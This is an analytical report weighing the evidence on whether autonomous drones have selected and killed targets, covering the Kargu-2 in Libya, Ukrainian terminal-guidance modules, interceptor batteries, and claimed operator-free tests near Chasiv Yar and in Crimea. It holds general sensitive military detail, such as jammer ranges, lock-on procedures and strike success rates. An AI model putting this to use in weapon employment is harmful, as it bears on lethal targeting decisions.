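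Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He added that Turkey never engaged a target it could not determine with complete certainty, and that its armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. Güleryüz had denied the capability, whereas Demir conceded that Turkey could field it but denied that the rules allowed its use. Demir also said navigation was under human control, while STM called it fully autonomous. These discrepancies may be slips in interviews and translation, but they make the denials less useful as technical evidence.

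Both men also had reasons to deny it. STM is affiliated with Demir's agency and was negotiating export sales, and the UN panel had just accused Turkey of repeatedly breaking the embargo. Neither man described a specific attack in Libya. Güleryüz explained how the drone is meant to work, and Demir explained the Turkish Armed Forces' procedures. Live Science noted that it was unclear whether Turkey had operated the Kargu-2s itself or supplied them to the Libyan government. A Libyan crew might have had Turkish advisers with it, or only a short course and the manual.

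Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) cites unnamed Turkish military sources who said that Kargu-2s had been used in Libya on multiple occasions. According to them, the drones flew autonomously only as far as the target area, and operators on the ground then decided on the strikes. Their statement that the drones were used in Libya is fairly credible, because it concedes the presence of a weapon that the embargo prohibited. Their claim that operators decided on the strikes protects Turkey, and nobody can check it without names, dates or units. The account is still more informative than the official denials, because it directly concerns Libya.

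### What a witness could have seen

If one of the panel's confidential sources was a soldier in a retreating convoy, that soldier could not have known whether a person or the software chose the targets. UNIDIR wrote that "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one". According to Dujardin, witnesses on the ground would have needed radio receivers and prior knowledge of the drone's frequencies to detect that a data link was missing, and they were very unlikely to have these.

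A source on the side using the drones would have been far more valuable, because someone who had launched them or trained the crews could have known exactly how they were set. The panel's phrase "confidential military sources" could mean people on either side, and much of the dispute depends on which kind of source the panel had.

Dujardin thinks that the panel had, at best, accounts from observers on the ground, and that it probably extrapolated the rest from STM's brochure at a time when killer robots were a popular topic. This would explain the missing footnote. Dujardin also argues that there was little point in flying the drone without a link, since it operated within a few kilometres of its crew. Crews usually have reason to fly without a link when the enemy is jamming, but in paragraph 63 a Turkish-made system was jamming Haftar's drones. That makes a deliberate choice to fly without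 a link somewhat less likely, but the drone could still have lost its link because of hills, faulty radios or interference from friendly jammers.

Dujardin goes too far, however, in concluding that the technology did not yet permit such attacks. Dujardin's argument is mostly about facial recognition, which would be difficult from a small moving drone. A drone needs much simpler software to attack the first vehicle it sees, and Dujardin accepts that the Kargu-2 could recognise vehicles and people. It would have been an unreliable weapon, but a crew could still have launched it.

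UNIDIR thought it impossible to say whether the attack counted as autonomous warfare. It guessed that the drones could identify moving objects but could not prioritise objectives, carry out complex tactics or apply the legal principles of conflict, and were therefore "probably not quite killer robots". That standard is stricter than the ICRC's definition, under which a drone can lack all three abilities and still count as an autonomous weapon. UNIDIR also treated the episode as proof that some armed groups will use autonomous weapons before the weapons are reliable. This may turn out to be true, but the attack does not prove it, because UNIDIR could not establish whether the drones had acted autonomously.

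Hitoshi Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute, considered the argument over the first death misguided from a humanitarian point of view. Retreating soldiers can be lawful targets, but anyone surrendering, unconscious or too badly hurt to fight is not. Nasu doubted that image processing could reliably detect internal injuries or recognise a soldier unable to throw away a weapon. Knowingly sending a drone that could not spare such people might amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law of war forbids. Commanders could avoid much of the risk to civilians by using the drone only in areas without civilians, and they would remain accountable either way.

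This is a useful correction, because a manually flown drone can also kill someone who is trying to surrender. But it still matters who chose the target. An investigator would ask what the operator saw on the video or, if nobody was watching, what the crew knew about the area and the software before launch. Nasu also assumed that the Kargu-2 could select human targets through machine learning, a capability that STM was disputing that month.

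Law students now study the episode in the ICRC's online casebook, where Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* presents the UN paragraphs for discussion, along with an article from The Verge and an ICRC statement. The casebook includes a warning that the facts in its cases may not always be proven. Yet a single sentence of the summary first describes an autonomous weapon that "might have been deployed" and then one that "targeted fleeing fighters". McDonald is more exact in the Verge article, saying that the Kargu-2 "is open to being used in an autonomous way" but "we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, so it would be hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

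### Explanations that fit the record

A crew may have launched a Kargu-2 towards a road full of retreating vehicles and let the software pick which one to attack. This explanation fits the words "programmed" and "find" better than any other, and it is consistent with what STM advertised in 2018.

The operator may instead have seen a convoy on the video, marked a truck and let the drone finish the attack. The drone would not have needed a data link at the end. Dujardin understood STM's videos this way, and it agrees with what the Turkish sources told Al-Monitor. In that case, the panel either used "find" carelessly or meant that the drone located again a target that someone had already chosen. A flight to fixed coordinates would fit about as well.

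Operators may also have steered every Kargu-2 by hand, and the panel may have described what the model could do, or what STM claimed it could do, as if crews had used it that way. The Kargu-2s may have done little of the damage, and Bayraktars may have carried out most of the attacks on convoys.

Operators probably chose the targets of any Kargu-2 strikes in Libya. That was the simplest way to use the drone, and a crew a few kilometres from a convoy would often have had a working link to it. But this is a judgment about ordinary practice, and it would be wrong if even one crew had used another setting.

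Live Science reported that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya. The wreck could help to identify the model and perhaps its software, though UNIDIR warned that even taking a weapon apart does not always reveal what it can do. To learn whether a person or the software chose a target, an investigator would have needed the settings the crew loaded before launch, or a recording from the ground control unit showing whether somebody marked the target and ordered the attack. Radio recordings might have shown whether commands were still reaching the drone as it dived. Testimony from the crew would have helped, particularly if they had been interviewed separately. All of this evidence would have had to concern a particular strike, but the panel gave no date or place for one.

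## How Ukrainian units use target-recognition software

Ukrainian drone pilots usually choose a target on the screen and let software fly the drone for the last few hundred metres. This is terminal guidance after a lock-on, so it does not count as autonomous engagement. The evidence for this practice is much better than the evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because pilots, manufacturers and officials have described it to several interviewers. But many of these people sell the technology or want more of it, and the Ukrainian military publishes little that outsiders could use to check their accounts.

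The most detailed study is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Kateryna Bondar wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers.

### Handing over the final approach

The pilot of a small first-person-view drone steers by live video and needs the data link until impact, but the link tends to fail shortly before then. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut the link within roughly 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. Even when the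 link works, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

A pilot can get around much of this by locking on before the drone comes within range of the jammer. CSIS describes the procedure for the VGI-9, which manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video, which has an enlarged inset for identifying objects. After confirming a target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock and the software flies the drone into the target. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour. The software can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but it can't reliably hit a chosen part of a tank, so the drone may only disable the tank.

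The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes TFL modules, which do much the same job. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving truck in the magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over. A module costs about $50 to $100, and dozens of drone manufacturers were already fitting it.

CSIS calls the last part of a VGI-9 attack a "fully autonomous strike", even though the pilot has already searched for, classified, selected and approved the target. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, and that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any uncrewed platform with basic automatic functions. When a Ukrainian unit reports an autonomous strike, it therefore most likely means that the drone locked on to a target the pilot had chosen.

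CSIS also describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop, because operators can override the software. Elsewhere, it writes that a drone locked on to its target from outside a jammer's range "proceeds without a human in the loop". Both descriptions are accurate, but for different moments of the attack. A person approves the strike and can call it off only until the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target.

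Units can also avoid jamming without target-recognition software by using fibre-optic drones. These trail a cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot keeps control until impact. A Ukrainian company commander quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in spring 2025 that Ukrainian forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones. The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" that May said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but units struggled to get quadcopters that had it within range of a target.

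Ukraine's long-range drones need software to navigate the hundreds of kilometres they fly into Russia, but people choose their targets with great care. One of these drones, the Lyutyi, is reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful Ukrainian attacks on oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that the mission plan was usually 15 or 20 pages long and described the target and the flight minute by minute. The final approach was mostly manual, and officials would not say how the operators kept in contact with a drone that far away.

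### Success rates, ranges and numbers

Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions by cheap first-person-view drones had a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, and that even highly skilled pilots managed only 30 to 50 percent. With software flying the final approach, interviewees put the rate at around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS adds that one or two drones could then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. That roughly matches the success rates, since a unit needs about eight attempts per hit on average at 12 percent and fewer than two at 75 percent.

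These figures are estimates by people in the business. CSIS says that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on them, but it doesn't mention a trial in which similar drones attacked similar targets with and without the software. Units may have saved the drones with the software for clear weather and large vehicles, which could have raised their success rate anyway. The summary claim that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits only the top of the 10 to 20 percent range for success without the software. Starting from 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold, and for a skilled pilot it might be less than double. A large improvement is plausible because losing the link is a common cause of failure, but its exact size is uncertain.

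The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) repeats the same figures a year later alongside news of an assault without infantry, which could make them look like new evidence. The article notes that unmanned operations are not necessarily autonomous. In a comparable attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

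Estimates of recognition range conflict. According to CSIS, it had improved from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" had complained of failures at 500 metres, perhaps referring to cheaper cameras. "Jack", a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, 2026) that a lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills, and that good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive. Range therefore depends partly on how much a unit will spend on a drone it expects to lose.

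In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, according to CSIS. That was equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale.

By August 2026, Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 kinds of system with AI or machine vision to strike targets, the computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *Сили оборони вже мають понад 70 систем з АІ і компʼютерним зором*. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), citing the defence ministry, reported 46 such products on Brave1 Market, the state marketplace where units can obtain equipment. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing or making drones with AI, and the ministry said it aimed to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

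These are counts of products, and a single product could account for ten drones or fifty thousand. The 46 products also include modules that only stabilise the flight or guide the final approach. The counts show that the software has spread since 2024, but not what share of drones carry it, let alone how often it chooses a target.

### The Saker Scout and software that finds targets

In October 2023, David Hambling, a journalist who had helped publicize the Kargu-2 passage, reported that a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout was finding and attacking Russian vehicles without human oversight. His source was the drone's developer, which said such attacks had taken place on a small scale. If the developer's statement is accepted as confirmation, this would be the first confirmed use of a drone with image recognition as an autonomous weapon.

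Nothing made public since then seems to settle whether it happened. No date, place or flight log is publicly known for an attack in which a Saker Scout chose the vehicle. CSIS concluded in 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", but it defined autonomy as the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that attacks the first thing resembling a tank would not meet that definition, even though it selects its own target, so the conclusion does not rule out the developer's claim. CSIS also wrote only that Ukrainian systems "typically" did not find, select and engage targets by themselves, which leaves room for exceptions. The claim is possible, but the evidence for it is little more than the developer's word.

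ZIR, another Ukrainian product described by CSIS, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and can lock on from a kilometre away. Its maker is pursuing full autonomy and told CSIS that a drone could be sent, without a link, to find and destroy targets in a specified zone. CSIS does not report that anyone had used it this way in combat. A crew could use the minivan category equally well to exclude civilian vehicles as targets or to include them.

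The Fourth Law treats terminal guidance as the first of five steps. The next four are dropping a bomb and flying home, recognising targets automatically, navigating without satellites, and taking off and landing without a pilot. When CSIS visited, the company was still testing automatic bombing and recognition. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, later told the BBC that a soldier would eventually press a button in a phone app and the drone would find the target, bomb it and return (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, 2025). He thought there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told the BBC that no such system existed yet, though Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

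Euromaidan Press, an English-language Ukrainian news site, interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in 2026 and similarly concluded that no single weapon could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot. But one interviewee, a drone developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability and that it was "not widely employed". Walrus expected more use within 18 months. The disagreement may be mostly about reliability. "Jack" said that systems which search, decide and attack unsupervised were still extremely difficult to make reliable at scale, which is compatible with a few existing and sometimes working.

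An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see, including tanks in fields. This is more persuasive than most of the manufacturers' figures, because the officer was admitting a weakness. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identified Russian equipment with over 80 percent certainty. That figure is the software's own score and doesn't show how often its answers are correct, which a buyer would need to know.

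The officer was also describing missed targets, which mostly waste drones. Mistaking a tractor or a friendly vehicle for a Russian one is much more serious if nobody checks the picture, and neither the officer nor Hipp said how often the software does this.

Anthony King, a scholar who studies war and AI, has said that very few of the millions of drones used in the war were fully autonomous. Nearly everything above supports this, but his remark is an impression, and "very few" of several million could still mean many attacks. If one in a thousand of the drones Ukraine built in 2024 had chosen its own target, that would be about 2,000 autonomous attacks. Nobody has published evidence for anything close to that number, apart from scattered claims like Saker's and an account of a test in 2024.

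### A ban known mostly from the companies it affects

The Ukrainian government forbids automating the last step of an attack, according to company sources. Small Wars Journal, an online military journal, also wrote in June 2026 that Ukraine's rules prohibited "fully autonomous targeting at the final stage", but it relied on others' reporting. No order, law or written policy containing the ban appears to be public.

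"Last step" here must mean the decision to strike, because the government buys modules that automate the last stretch of flight and can hardly have banned them. The ban might apply to every weapon or only to those that attack people and vehicles, and it might allow exceptions for tests. It might not be an order at all, since a ministry could achieve much the same result by refusing to approve or buy products with an automatic mode. Some restriction probably exists, because a company that wants to sell automatic weapons has little reason to invent a rule against them.

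In August 2026 the defence ministry said that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop and that a person always makes the final decision to strike, according to InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026). The announcement concerned software that searches photographs and video for Russian positions and saves analysts up to 90 percent of their time. When the ministry said "always", it may not have been thinking of a drone that has lost its link. The ministry's AI centre, A1, which opened in March 2026, also endorses a human in the loop, and LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) took its headline from the view that reaching 100 percent autonomy is not the question. Myronenko told the BBC that the final decision should rest with a human. These are statements of principle, and a soldier could be disciplined for violating them only if an order made them a duty.

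Even a written ban would be hard to apply, because CSIS found that Ukraine had not defined the relevant terms. For example, a pilot might see a tank enter a wood and then lose the link to the drone, which later attacks a tank at the edge of the same wood. Whether the software selected that tank depends on the definition of "select". CSIS also reported that military authorities were developing regulations and procedures, mainly to standardise procurement.

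Major Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian officer, has said that his regiment uses no system that selects and engages targets on its own. His statement is more useful than a general one because an officer is well placed to know what equipment his regiment has and how its crews use it. But it covers only one regiment, and an officer would be unlikely to tell a journalist if his crews were breaking a government ban.

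Some manufacturers voluntarily limit what their weapons can do without a human. DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but it does not offer automatic fire. Vadym, who runs the company and withheld his surname, told the BBC that the software might not distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, since both may be wearing the same uniform. "We can enable it," he said, once the company had more experience and feedback from ground forces.

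### ALITA and the drones that hunt other drones

The Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center makes ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptors (drones that destroy other drones in the air) run by two operators. Every step of an attack can be manual or automatic, but the company says the government's ban keeps a person in the last step. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom Small Wars Journal identifies as the maker of a 64-drone battery, thinks the rules should change.

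If the company's description is accurate, ALITA could engage targets without human approval, but a rule requires it. Operators could satisfy that rule while giving each target very little scrutiny. With the whole battery in the air, each operator would be responsible for 32 interceptors. Even at five seconds per approval, the last interceptor would wait more than two and a half minutes. During a large raid, the operators would have to let some targets pass or start approving whatever the software proposed.

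The targets are mostly Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Next-generation interceptors* that a new interceptor automated 95 percent of the process, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed, and that it had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The developer, MaXon Systems, took it from concept to combat in less than a year, according to ArmyInform's *Ukrainian-made interceptor drones are already autonomously take down Shahed-type UAVs* (2026).

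Despite such headlines, an operator selects a Shahed in the software and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the area, recognises the Shahed with its camera and locks on. The ministry didn't explain what its 95 percent figure measures, but the remaining five percent seems to include both selecting the target and approving the attack.

MaXon's interceptor is close to the grey area of weapons that lock on only after launch. The operator picks one Shahed, but the camera searches for any object of that kind. If two are flying close together, the interceptor may hit the other one. This matters far less than it would with trucks, because Ukraine wants to destroy both. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says the operator can cancel the attack at any moment. But Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that Russian manufacturers have begun to fit jammers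 to attack drones. The command to cancel may therefore be least likely to arrive when the interceptor is close to its target.

Supporters of automatic interception argue that it avoids most of the objections to autonomous attacks on the ground. A Shahed has no crew, so the software doesn't have to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. Few civilian objects resemble a Shahed in shape and speed, and one that gets through may kill people in a city. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons would still cover a fully automatic interceptor, as it does automatic naval guns.

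They also argue that humans have become too slow. Jet-powered versions of the Russian drones now reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can leave mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from the ground, as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. At those speeds, a drone flies 800 metres to a kilometre in that time.

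The need for speed is a better argument for automatic aiming than for automatic approval. A fire group has to wait until the drone is within range of its guns, but an interceptor's operator can select a target that radar has been following for some time, so approving it with one click at the start adds little delay. The argument for automatic approval is stronger when dozens of drones arrive together or when a small drone dives on a trench. To defend trenches, The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would watch the sky and take off by themselves.

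Interceptors could also hit one of Ukraine's own many drones by mistake, and wreckage from a correct interception can still fall on a house. These risks seem manageable if the engagement area is well chosen, and they are much smaller than the risks of letting software pick vehicles on a road. If Ukraine relaxes its ban, starting with interceptors would be the most defensible choice.

### Signs that practice is shifting

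Ukraine's defence ministry has described how software guides its "middle strike" drones, which attack Russian supplies and equipment up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated grid on the map, where onboard systems take over both navigation and targeting. The software compares the video with patterns it has learned, places a tracking marker on an object it recognises as a valid target, and guides the drone into a dive.

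The account does not mention anyone approving the target. If nobody does, these are autonomous engagements, and the ministry is either wrong that a human always makes the final decision or using "decision" to mean the choice of grid. But an operator may see the marker appear and confirm it, and the ministry or the journalist may have left out this step because the article was about the software. The ministry says it uses AI in this zone because of heavy jamming, though it mainly refers to satellite navigation. A drone can lose satellite positioning and keep its video link, so an operator might still be able to confirm the target. A recording of the operator's screen during a strike would show whether anyone approved that target.

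Russian troops have started painting high-contrast stripes on vehicles, apparently to confuse the recognition software they think Ukrainian drones use. The stripes do not show whether the troops expect the software to choose targets or only to help a pilot find them.

In October 2026, Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published Кузаков and Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it. Now without an operator"). The speaker quoted beneath the headline seems to describe software that finds targets for a pilot, although the headline, taken literally, claims autonomous engagement. "You may not even see this target", the speaker says, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it, which is meant for somebody to look at. A month earlier, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) had reported that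 the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

Even on the cautious reading, the pilot's job has changed since CSIS did its interviews. The VGI-9 pilot searched the video, confirmed a target by eye, then switched on the lock. The pilot in the Radio Svoboda report may approve an attack on something too small or too well hidden for a person to make out. A human would still be in the loop, but would have only the square on the video as evidence that the object is a military vehicle.

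## Ukraine's reported tests without an operator

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has said that Ukraine once sent out attack drones with nobody watching the video. He runs Aero Center, the company behind the ALITA interceptor battery, and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. Matthew Sparkes reported the claim on 10 June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Seven weeks later Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. Neither man has published anything that would let outsiders verify any of the strikes.

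### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. They then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched the area and attacked whatever it found. They had no data link. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

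If this account is accurate, these were autonomous engagements, because software selected the soldiers and the truck as targets after people had chosen the place and time. As with the Kargu-2, the software would not have needed to be very advanced to attack whatever appeared there.

The date of the test is unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, which fits "two years ago". But SOFX, a military news site, places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's big counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by the summer of 2024 Russian troops were attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or the test may be a year older than most reports imply. Anyone checking the story against satellite images or Russian casualty notices would need to know which summer to search.

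### What connects the bodies to the drones

Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but was not at the test, and he has not named the unit that carried it out. His account is therefore secondhand, and whoever told him could not have watched the attack either. The crew presumably saw ten drones take off in the right direction, but without a link they could not have seen whether the drones reached the area, whether the software detected anyone, or what the drones hit.

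The only reported observation comes from the piloted drones, which arrived afterward. A pilot who sees two bodies and a truck can often tell that the soldiers are dead and perhaps that they are Russian, but it is much harder to tell what killed them. Artillery, mortars, mines and other units' piloted drones were constantly killing soldiers along this part of the front. Bodies could lie there for weeks and wrecked trucks for months, so a careful search might have found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck even if all ten quadcopters had crashed without hitting a target.

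The unit may have had better grounds for its conclusion. Ukrainian units film their sectors for much of the day, and someone who had seen the same truck moving an hour earlier would have had good reason to think the test drones hit it. Quadcopter fragments beside the truck would also have supported that conclusion. No such footage seems to be public, and nobody from the unit has come forward. Gerald Mako, who wrote the *Small Wars Journal* article, points out that drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes an attack harder to verify and easier to deny.

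Even if the account is accurate, the result was modest. One drone could have killed both soldiers and wrecked the truck, or three drones could have hit one target each, so the ten drones made between one and three known hits. CSIS's interviewees reported roughly the same success rate for ordinary piloted drones, and a far higher one for drones with terminal guidance. The other seven to nine drones may have hit nothing, or something that nobody found. In a mode that attacks anything, they could have hit a Ukrainian patrol or a soldier trying to surrender. InternetUA, relaying an article from the technology site Ars Technica, mentioned the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and noted that it was unclear how the drones compared with human pilots at choosing and attacking targets.

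### Kokhanovskyy's interest in the story

Kokhanovskyy wants looser rules and would benefit from them. He is co-owner and chief executive of Aero Center, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, and the ban on automating the last step restricts the company's ALITA battery. His account that Ukraine automated that step two years ago makes the ban look out of date and advertises the company's software. Tom's Hardware reports that other speakers at the London event described talks between government decision-makers and defence companies about relaxing the rules, so his account also served as an argument in those talks.

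Some of the same facts make it less likely that he invented the attack outright. He was a guest of his own government's embassy, yet he described an attack that fits badly with the government's official position and could raise awkward legal questions for the unit. Someone inventing a success to sell drones would also probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and would be unlikely to add that the project then stopped.

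Kokhanovskyy probably believes that the test took place, but he could still be wrong about whether the drones killed anyone. The unit had received new equipment from a supplier and may have wanted to send back good news, or it may have made an honest mistake about two bodies.

The defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions, which is weak evidence either way. It could easily have denied a test that never happened, but ministries at war leave many questions unanswered, and it would have had reasons not to confirm even a completely successful test. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, but another unit could still have carried out a single test.

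Some other outlets soon treated the claim as confirmed, but *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German news broadcaster ntv, presented it as a weapons producer's assertion. On the same day, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings and changed "a couple" of soldiers to two, though it added "if true". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. No second source had appeared in the meantime, so the claim still rested only on the manufacturer's word.

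The word "first" is also doubtful, given the earlier claims about the Kargu-2 and the Saker Scout. Kokhanovskyy's account goes further than those claims in one respect, because someone connected with the weapon says it killed people.

### A test that led nowhere

"We tried it," Kokhanovskyy said. He described it as a single test and said the project stopped because of the rules. If he is right about the deaths, Ukraine has used an autonomous weapon against people. No one has reported a second mission, and there is no sign that the army bought the drones or trained other crews to use them. Experts told the news outlet Komersant Ukrainian that such technology was not yet in wide use.

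The explanation about the rules leaves it unclear whether the ban on automating the last step existed at the time of the test. If it did, the unit either broke it or had permission for a trial. If the ban came later, the test may have violated no Ukrainian rule then in force, and might have prompted the government to write one. The text of the ban is not public, so its date cannot be used to settle the question.

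Poor results could also have ended the project. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, one academic who commented to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. That conclusion is too strong, since nobody has published a comparison. But armies often drop equipment after a disappointing trial, and a manufacturer would rather blame regulations than his product. Poor results and regulations may both have played a part.

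The unit tried this test once and did not repeat it for two years. Even if every detail of the report is true, it is weak evidence for Mako's claim that it is "a signal of where battlefield practice is headed". The strikes in Crimea would be better evidence.

### Strikes in Crimea

Shortly after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him, Fedorov told *The New York Times* about a drone that chooses targets autonomously and has no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Crimea but was not mass-producing it. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises an August article in which the newspaper returned to these tests. According to Meduza, the tests were continuing and there were no reports of deaths from them.

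Fedorov was in a far better position than Kokhanovskyy to know about the tests, because he had run the defence ministry for six months, until July 2026, and would have had access to reports on them. But he is also Ukraine's best-known advocate of robot warfare. He told Kramer that if he went into business he would choose a company with a promising military technology, and he gave this drone as one example. He may therefore have a financial interest in the weapon's reputation, though he did not exaggerate how far its development had got.

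The wording about choosing targets is Kramer's paraphrase, and it could describe two different kinds of attack. A crew might send the drone to a fuel depot and let the software decide which tank to hit, so a person would have assessed the site, if not the tank. Or the crew might send it to a stretch of road to attack any military truck, and nobody would have assessed the target. Either way, the drone had no radio connection, so no operator could approve the target it found. Fedorov did not say what the drones attacked, how many flew, or how anyone learned the results.

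Crimea would make military sense as a place for such a test. Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that at long range an operator often cannot see the target because of limits on the radio signal. Crimea also has no Ukrainian trenches for the software to mistake for Russian ones, as there were near Chasiv Yar. It does have many civilians, and the risk to them would depend heavily on where the crews drew the engagement area.

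The tests are hard to reconcile with the ban, unless it has exceptions. They also don't show that software chose the targets in Ukraine's wider campaign against Crimea. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia suffering 'one crisis after another' as Ukraine's drones hammer Crimea* (2026) reported that on 1 July Fedorov, who was still minister, credited the growing number of strikes there to a "new technological stage of the war". That phrase could refer to better navigation or to more and cheaper drones.

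Fedorov has also used similar language about weapons whose operators may have chosen the targets. In May 2025, as minister for digital transformation, he announced a carrier drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and releases them. They then "autonomously find and attack targets" such as aircraft, air defence systems and critical infrastructure, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. According to the manufacturer's description in Janes, the software compares the video with satellite imagery, approaches the target and identifies it with two cameras.

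Much of this equipment stands in places that Ukraine can photograph beforehand, so a crew may have picked one aircraft and relied on the software to recognise it when the drone arrived. If the software could instead choose any aircraft on the airfield, then a Ukrainian minister had announced autonomous engagements in combat more than a year before he spoke about Crimea.

Headlines make the same confusion worse. Головне в Україні's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("Drones with AI find and destroy targets themselves", 2026) covers a defence ministry trial in September of terminal guidance modules for attacking moving ground targets. Seven manufacturers took part, and the ministry recommended buying from six of them. In the interview about Crimea, Kramer was more specific, distinguishing choosing the target from flying to it and mentioning the missing radio connection.

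### What Ukrainian officials say they want

Fedorov's ambitions have grown along with the technology. When he was digital minister, he told the German newspaper *Welt* that systems able to lock on to a target were still being tested (a Ukrinform headline read *Prototypes of AI drones may appear on battlefield before year-end*). He later told Resilience Media, a defence technology outlet, that the goal was "a fully automated frontline", held by robots instead of people.

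As defence minister, he argued publicly that autonomous weapons would protect the countries that had them, calling them "the new nuclear weapons" in an interview for *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026). But that article, published in May, says he expected machines to make lethal decisions "someday", and it does not mention Crimea. The tests may have started after the interview, or he may have kept quiet about them.

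His aides told Kramer that the software was mostly learning to identify equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry's library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos also includes footage of people running or hiding as drones approach. A model trained on such footage could help a pilot notice a soldier in a treeline, or let a drone attack that soldier without a pilot. The ministry has opened its data to companies from allied countries, which must hand over the AI models they train on it.

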